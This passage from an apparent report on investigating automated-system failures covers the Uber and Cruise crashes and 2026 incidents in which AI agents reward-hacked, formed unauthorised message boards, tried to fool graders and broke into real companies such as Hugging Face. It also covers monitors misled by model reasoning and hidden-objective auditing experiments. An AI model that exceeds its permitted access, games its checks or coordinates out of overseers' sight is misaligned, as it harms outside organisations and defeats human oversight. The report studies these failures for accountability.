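By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had predicted a collision. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The NTSB reports that Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

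After that second, the code checked whether braking at the maximum allowed rate, 7 metres per second squared, would prevent the crash. If so, the car would brake that hard. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. By then, braking within that limit could not prevent the crash, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

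By a rough calculation, removing the delay alone would have changed little in this crash because of Uber's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres away. Stopping in time would have taken around 8.5 metres per second squared, more than Uber's limit allowed, so the car would have hit her even with no delay. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Under that limit, braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the build-up limit, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

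#### The operator and the company

The operator could have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events. The tablet's records showed no sign that she had used it, while records from a streaming service showed that her personal phone had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

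The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and blamed Uber's poor safety culture for several contributing factors. People are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and Uber did little to guard against this. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from inside the cars, but over about a year they caught 18 operators using phones. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. The NTSB listed two further factors: the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

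The software faults and the human ones both help explain the woman's death, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it and better software alone might have too.

#### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians who might cross anywhere, and to brake immediately in an emergency, even when braking can only reduce the harm. It also left Volvo's braking system on, put two people in each car and limited its tests to 25 mph.

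The effect on others was uneven. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the state's July 2018 guidance on testing. It was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for permits, and by late 2019 all had two operators in each car. Arizona suspended Uber but didn't change its rules, so any other company could still test there as Uber had. It's harder to tell whether other developers checked their tracking software for the same flaw, because companies seldom publish how that software is designed.

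### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost track of a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit the woman, who had stopped in the road, and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then moved off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, a technical one from the engineering firm Exponent and one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel into how the company had dealt with officials. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both. Philip Koopman, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, found a sequence with several chances to do better:

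- 4.8 seconds before impact, the taxi's own predictions for the other car and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but the software didn't consider that possibility.
- At 2.9 seconds the other car hit her, in view of the taxi's cameras.
- At 2.0 seconds the taxi stopped tracking her reliably.
- At 0.78 seconds she entered its lane. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have avoided her completely.
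- At 0.25 seconds the taxi sent its commands to steer and brake, because something was occupying the road ahead. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

The taxi stopped and, a twentieth of a second later, began to pull over. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, which it responded to by moving to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise said a mapping error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The woman's legs remained visible to a side camera, and the system detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them. The taxi stopped again only because a wheel was slipping, and otherwise might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

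#### Two readings of the same data

Exponent found no hardware or software failure, in the sense that every part worked as designed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's conclusion that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. Cruise went further and wrote that its taxi had "unavoidably" struck her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding about braking at 0.78 seconds, which Koopman highlighted. He also notes that the taxi had been speeding up earlier, while she was walking across its lane, because a learned model predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived.

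These accounts rely on the same recordings but differ over whether to judge the software against its design or against a careful driver. The software did not depart from its design, but a careful driver would probably have done better. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm found that over 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to show the officials a full video and let them ask questions, but connection problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive the officials. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise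 and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company halted its driving operations nationwide. In November it filed a recall and updated the software. Its chief executive and other senior staff also left. The recall covered only Cruise's vehicles and did not require other companies to check whether theirs could drive off with a person underneath.

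### What replay can prove

All these investigators had records of what their systems had done. Logs can reveal mistakes by witnesses, as they did in Tempe, and by companies. Cruise's staff learned about the dragging from video after the company had issued a statement to the press.

Logs show the order of events, but proving a cause requires running the same input through the software again with one thing changed. The top-k investigation came closest to this, because engineers could run the same short program on two kinds of processor and compare the results. Anthropic's test of the length limit in Claude Code used a similar method, removing one line at a time.

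The driving investigations didn't isolate causes as cleanly. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave the NTSB a playback of the recorded sensor data that showed what the system had registered at each moment. Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. But the old version had never classified her correctly, and Uber had changed several other things by then, so the simulation can't show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough on its own. A cleaner test would run the recording through the old software twice, once unchanged and once with only the history rule altered.

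Volvo also simulated its own braking system, which Uber had switched off. It tried 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, supported the result by driving a standard Volvo of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

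#### Where reading the code stops helping

Replay reveals much less about the learned parts of the system. The recordings show that Uber's system classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, but not why. The NTSB wrote at one point that the system never recognised her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. But it also found that the system could identify pedestrians and could sometimes predict that they would cross mid-block. The missing crosswalk explains the wrong prediction better than it explains the wrong label. Nobody could find a line of code that produced the label "bicycle", because the classifier's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted in training.

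Investigators could still alter the recorded sensor data, by removing the bicycle, brightening the scene or changing the pedestrian's coat, and see which change made the system recognise her. That would show what caused this mistake, but not how the classifier would label someone pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley.

Engineers can often work around a classifier they don't understand by writing rules that still work when it is wrong. One such rule is to keep an object's history when its label changes, which would help with trolleys as well as bicycles. A rule against moving after hitting something that might be a person would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, whatever kind of impact the software detected. But a stopped car may block traffic or an ambulance, and the rules themselves can cause failures. Uber's one-second delay was such a rule, written to keep the car from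 reacting to false alarms.

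## Training that rewarded cheating: the OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could attack software. It ran them as agents in a closed research environment, without the safeguards it puts around its commercial products. The agents got out onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on production servers and copied private code. OpenAI had given them exercises to solve and had not asked them to attack a real company. No single line of code made them do this, just as none produced the label that Uber's classifier gave the pedestrian in Tempe, so finding the cause means looking at the agents' training.

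### How training can reward cheating

OpenAI gives an example of reward hacking in its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August. OpenAI had asked an agent to re-create a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. Instead, the agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. It earned a reward for this, and training then made the behaviour more likely.

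The score measured whether the copy matched the original, which was roughly the right thing to measure, but it did not measure how the agent had produced the copy. With GPT-4o, the suspected reward was itself the wrong measure, because it tracked whether users liked an answer.

Tasks that nobody can complete honestly make this worse. Let *R*꜀ be the reward for cheating and *R*ₕ the reward for an honest attempt. Under the idealised model of training used earlier for GPT-4o's flattery, each round multiplies the odds that the agent cheats by

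*e*^(*β*(*R*꜀ − *R*ₕ))

If honest attempts succeed as reliably as cheating, both earn the same reward and the odds of cheating stay the same. If the task is broken, an honest attempt earns 0 and a successful cheat earns 1. With *β* = 2, the odds of cheating then grow about 7.4 times each round. A cheat tried in 0.1% of attempts would reach 0.7% after one round, 5.2% after two and 28.8% after three. These numbers are invented. The habit would also still have to carry over to other tasks, as OpenAI believes the goblins did.

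OpenAI's training included broken tasks. One told an agent to create a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gained access it was not supposed to have, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task has an intended solution.

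### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. A different kind of evidence supports each part.

| Claim | What OpenAI published | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and probing beyond the permitted limits | Examples that earned reward, and rates that rose during training | Trend |
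| Impossible tasks drew agents into the improper activity | 93% of the tasks agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had solved | Correlation |
| Longer work increased the risk | Agents took part more often at higher effort settings | Correlation, though OpenAI chose the settings |
| Training in teamwork carried over to improvised channels | Serious unauthorised communication rose during one training run | Trend, plus an inference about its origin |
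| Production instructions and software suppress the behaviour | A rate below 1% of the baseline | Preliminary experiment |

#### Cheating during training

OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought that agents had written during past training runs. Cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. They also increasingly probed the surrounding computer systems in one of the runs that trained the internal research model that drove most of the attack.

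Rewards for cheating would produce such a rise, but so would a general increase in ability, since a more capable agent finds more exploits. A change in the mix of tasks could also produce it. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without the broken and exploitable tasks, and it reports no such ablation. OpenAI has therefore named rewarded cheating as a cause without isolating its effect, though the examples show that at least some cheating did earn reward.

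The model's training history is more closely linked to the incident. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet. OpenAI trained the internal model during this period, so the agents in July may have been repeating something close to what they had been exposed to in training.

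OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and agents had started a new board by 8 July, so they didn't need the old messages to do it. Either the model had learned the habit or the agents worked it out again from what they could see. An investigator could test which by putting a model trained before May into the same environment.

#### Impossible tasks and persistence

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

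The correlation is very strong, but part of it may reflect how long the agents ran. An agent that can't solve its task may continue for days, which gives it more time to come across the board than an agent that solves its task and stops. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. Because OpenAI set that amount, this comparison would be close to an experiment if agents at every setting received the same tasks, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

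Neither result shows whether *training* a model to be persistent made the attack more likely. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare the internal model, which it had trained for persistence and teamwork, with a similar model that had received less of that training. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of comparable scale, also took part in the attack, but with far fewer agents. That difference doesn't answer the question, because it also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

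#### Learned teamwork

OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels when the tool was switched off. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but there was a sharp rise in more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were supposed to keep separate.

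OpenAI believes the agents had generalised from training with the official collaboration tool, where cooperation led to rewards. This is plausible, but a broken task could also teach an agent to ask for help if the help led to a reward. Training a copy of the model without the tool would show how much the tool mattered.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the two initially planned. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later.

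The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test contributed. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the explanation of training's role relies on OpenAI's own review. OpenAI's report drew on the outside investigation, so agreement between the two on other points is not fully independent confirmation.

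The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so they looked for ways to fool that check.

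The evidence includes a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 and solutions for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and note that the two motives often overlapped.

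According to the investigators, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. The attack therefore resulted partly from the agents' mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. If they had known there was no check, many might have cheated within the test without attacking Hugging Face.

As a remedy, keeping the answers off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI emphasises, but it would do little to stop agents that already have the answers from trying to find out how the grading works.

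#### Why agents helped one another

Reward hacking doesn't easily explain all of this behaviour. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. Agents that cared only about their own scores would have had little reason to do this. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that its own chances might already be close to zero, so it would lose little by sacrificing them, but others referred to helping their peers. OpenAI's account of learned teamwork fits these cases better than rewarded cheating alone. A researcher also pointed out to the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, but the investigators couldn't pursue this within their remit.

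The group also seems to have affected individual agents' decisions. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Many had written that the attack was outside the task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

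#### How far to trust the findings

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, especially since other copies of the same model had joined the attack.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board, and some transcripts contained false entries that agents had made as small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that no unmarked removal was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged being aware that it didn't want to discourage other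 companies from inviting investigators, but stood by its conclusions.

OpenAI had deactivated the internal model and locked it away, so the investigators could not run it. They could read why an agent appeared to join the attack, but they couldn't rerun the agent with one fact changed to see whether it would still have joined.

### Anthropic's incidents and its second explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected to the internet.

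Three models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

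Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A *harness* is the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to tools. In Anthropic's view, the models had behaved more or less reasonably given the false information in their instructions. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its newest model had stopped.

In a later assessment, Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It attributed the incidents to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It conceded that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on "what Claude said it believed". It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model had tried to abandon its exercise, but a fault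 in the harness prevented it.

#### Changing one fact at a time

The new explanation is better supported because Anthropic could rerun its models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what they had seen. This is the kind of replay that would have isolated the causes in Uber's software. The results for Opus 4.7 were clear:

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 still acted against the real company |
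|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was a long-established business | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. This fits the model's reasoning, in which it treated the company as real but as part of the exercise.

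By contrast, when Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system.

In July, Anthropic was optimistic partly because the internal research model had decided to stop. That decision also turned out to be weaker evidence than it had seemed. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run was probably lucky.

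The same caution applies to the motives METR inferred for OpenAI's agents, because METR also relied on what the agents wrote. The agents' actions and messages support METR's reading, but nobody has tested it by editing a transcript so that an agent learns there is no check on how it got its answer.

#### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder versions appeared in training, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't detect it. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning, 1.7% midway and 2.0% near the end. Anthropic took the lack of an increase as a sign that its training did not directly encourage this reasoning.

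Stable rates are no more conclusive than the rising rates OpenAI reported. A behaviour can stay at 2% because training neither rewards nor punishes it, or because training rewards it on a few tasks and punishes it on others. The severe form might also depend on situations that are rare in training.

Anthropic found a possible connection to OpenAI's broken tasks. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended because of design faults. Anthropic hasn't shown that these episodes caused the later incident.

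Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. It reports that adding more training tasks designed to teach good behaviour lowered biased reasoning on a separate test, and thinks this may explain part of the improvement in newer models. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models caused serious harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

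Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information with it. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. If it can also examine training records, it could answer the question of where the behavior came from, which is part of its proposal for such investigations but which it had to leave out at OpenAI.

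### Adding the suspected cause

Anthropic came closest to reproducing OpenAI's incident, in a simplified simulation. It included an exercise that a model could not complete honestly, a message board with notes from other agents, and a simulated Hugging Face that was easy to attack. The eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested never attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%).

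The ordinary Opus 4.8 was among the eight models that never attacked, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training a model to cheat. The result supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating can lead to such an attack, and it comes from another developer's model. However, Anthropic deliberately trained the altered version to cheat, whereas OpenAI's model was accidentally rewarded for cheating among many other tasks. The simulation also already included a message board, so it can't explain why OpenAI's agents created one.

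Anthropic ran this test after the attack, so it was not a prediction, but some earlier experiments had pointed in the same direction. OpenAI's 2025 work on persona features had found that rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning could make a reasoning model misaligned on unrelated questions. This was a reason to expect that rewarding cheating might have effects outside the tasks where it occurred. But those experiments mostly measured answers to questions, so they gave little basis for predicting that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, or that they would attack another company to find out about a grading system.

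OpenAI's own records contained a more specific warning. In May, agents had been leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found agents in an ExploitGym run using the package store as a message board, and the staff on duty advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. OpenAI paused some tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July. It now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Anthropic likewise admits that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. That testing had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

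### What the production prompt changes

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the system prompt and harness that OpenAI uses in production, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler prompts it normally gives research models.

This is an experiment, and a reduction of that size is unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small. It shows that the same model can be much safer in one setting than in another. Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7 support this, since a clear note from the operator stopped that model completely.

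By the standard used in this report, though, the production setup is still a patch. It doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model learned in training remains, much as GPT-5.5's habit remained after OpenAI's instruction about goblins. It also changes the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show which helped. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and doesn't name the model it tested. That model may not have been the one behind most of the attack. OpenAI stopped running the attacking model on 25 July and made it unavailable even to its own researchers.

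Instructions had also failed once already, when the ExploitGym prompt told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents on the board worked hard to get around that rule. The production prompt more broadly tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which may work better. But a test on individual agents might not predict how a large group would behave. In July, a few agents made the important discoveries and hundreds of others followed. A hundredfold reduction might leave too few agents to start a group, or it might leave one capable agent whose messages persuade the rest.

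OpenAI also plans to change its training by penalising unsafe behaviour across more of its reinforcement learning, reducing opportunities to exploit graders, and setting thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour rises during a run. If these changes work and OpenAI's explanation is right, new models should score much lower on the same test even with the simple research prompt. Testing them only with the production prompt would hide the difference, because that prompt already brings the rate close to zero.

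## What investigators could see, and whether they can find a known cause

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has traced its agents' break-ins to particular training tasks, although both could search their own records. Outsiders have had far less information, which is one reason so many accounts of AI failures name a cause and go no further. It is also unclear how often an investigator with full access would find the right cause.

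### What a root-cause investigation needs

In July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a procedure for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log them systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

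METR asks for a lot of access. The table compares its list with what outsiders had.

| What METR wants investigators to have | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Public chatbot failures, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents | Sometimes, while the product was still in service |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments where the incident happened | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps | Screenshots and public posts |
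| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Journalists' sources, mainly on GPT-4o |
| AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope | None |
| Ablations that remove parts of the training data | None | None on the models that failed |

Outsiders had neither of the items in the last two rows, which matter most for faults that arise in training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Its six-day investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower ones.

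### What OpenAI's terms left out

OpenAI asked for the last of the seven agreed questions, whether the test had contributed. The investigators could therefore examine the test's design as a possible cause, but not the training.

OpenAI also redacted some context about how the main model had been trained and used, to protect its intellectual property. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can still follow the argument, but they have less material to check METR's interpretation of the agents' motives.

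The way OpenAI chose the transcripts also limited what investigators could learn from them about causes. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 that mentioned the main message board. This second set was good evidence for reconstructing the attack, because it covered nearly all the agents on the board. But neither search would have found an agent that met an impossible task, failed and stopped.

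Those agents would have made a useful comparison group. A doctor who studies only people with lung cancer can find out how many smoked, but needs people without cancer to learn whether smoking made a difference. Most of the agents that took the test never used the board. If agents that gave up honestly had reasoned about the scorer just as often, that reasoning would not explain why the others attacked.

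Even the surviving records might not be intact. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on the 20th. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages, since the attempts it saw had failed, but it can't rule this out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the order of events and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

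### Secrets and independence

The reward weights, the mix of training tasks and the order of training are the most likely places to find the cause of a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but they are also what a rival would most like to copy, so companies have a reason to limit what outsiders publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Experts also worry that the companies choose who reviews them. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and METR has admitted that a related concern affected its wording about OpenAI.

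Anthropic's terms have since become more generous. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators start on much less generous terms. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example,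 still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold even when it cooperates with a review. The 11-week project, which began before this arrangement, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not any incident. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

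Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that METR worries about.

This argument is stronger for research methods than for the causes of failures. An investigator could retrain a model without a suspected reward and publish how often each version misbehaves, while keeping the reward's weight and other training details private. OpenAI's goblin postmortem similarly reported how often the Nerdy reward favoured creature words but did not describe the datasets. Outsiders would still have to trust the investigator, but they would know that somebody other than the developer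 had seen the result.

### Full access may not be enough

Anthropic had access to its own models, staff and training records, but still found no single root cause for Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its first search for incidents relied on AI agents, which missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

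The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But AI reviewers can be misled by the text they read. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

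Asking the model directly was also unreliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it had known its actions could do real harm, and it was more likely to say it had when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Analysis of its internal activations gave only weak evidence that its statements sometimes differed from its internal state.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that establishing why a model did something alarming should be a field of its own, called *model forensics*. The post points out that a harmful action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned, and that when researchers have looked more closely, they have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's longer investigation, however, put more of the blame on the models than its first account had. Investigators can therefore blame a model too much or too little, and in real incidents nobody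 has a known correct answer to show which error is more common.

### Looking for a planted fault

Researchers can plant a fault themselves, so that they know the cause and can check investigators' findings against it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in an experiment they called an auditing game. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

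The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model went on to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

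Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included trying to provoke revealing answers, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders like those OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

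This is encouraging evidence for METR's list, since the only team that failed had access similar to an ordinary user's. But there were just four teams, and they also differed in their members and methods, so the result doesn't show that access made the difference.

#### Automated investigators

Incidents involving hundreds of agents produce more text than people can read, so developers will probably use AI investigators. Later in 2025 Anthropic tested three such investigators on models with planted faults. The first, an open-ended investigator, could talk with the hidden-objective model and inspect its internal features. In realistic conditions it identified the root cause in 10 to 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

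The improvement shows that repeated attempts help. If each attempt has an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. But someone still has to recognise a correct report among the wrong ones, which is harder in a real incident because nobody can look up the answer afterwards.

The second agent had the easier job of writing tests for suspected behaviours described to it, and 88% of its tests could distinguish an altered model from a normal one. A third agent, which tried many lines of questioning quickly, found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that the researchers had planted through system prompts. AI investigators were therefore better at confirming or noticing a behaviour than at explaining it. For example, an auditor who notices that a model keeps putting chocolate in recipes still has to work out that it does so to get a higher score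 from a reward model.

AuditBench, a larger test from 2026, contains 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or opposition to AI regulation, which it doesn't disclose when asked. Tools that did well when tested alone often did little to help an AI investigator that had to decide when to use them. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied questions.

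This seems to conflict with the auditing game, where the team without internal access failed. One explanation is that investigators in AuditBench have to identify a hidden behaviour, which they can discover by provoking it, whereas teams in the auditing game had to find the objective behind many behaviours. People may also make better use of internal access than AI investigators do.

#### What a planted cause can show about a natural one

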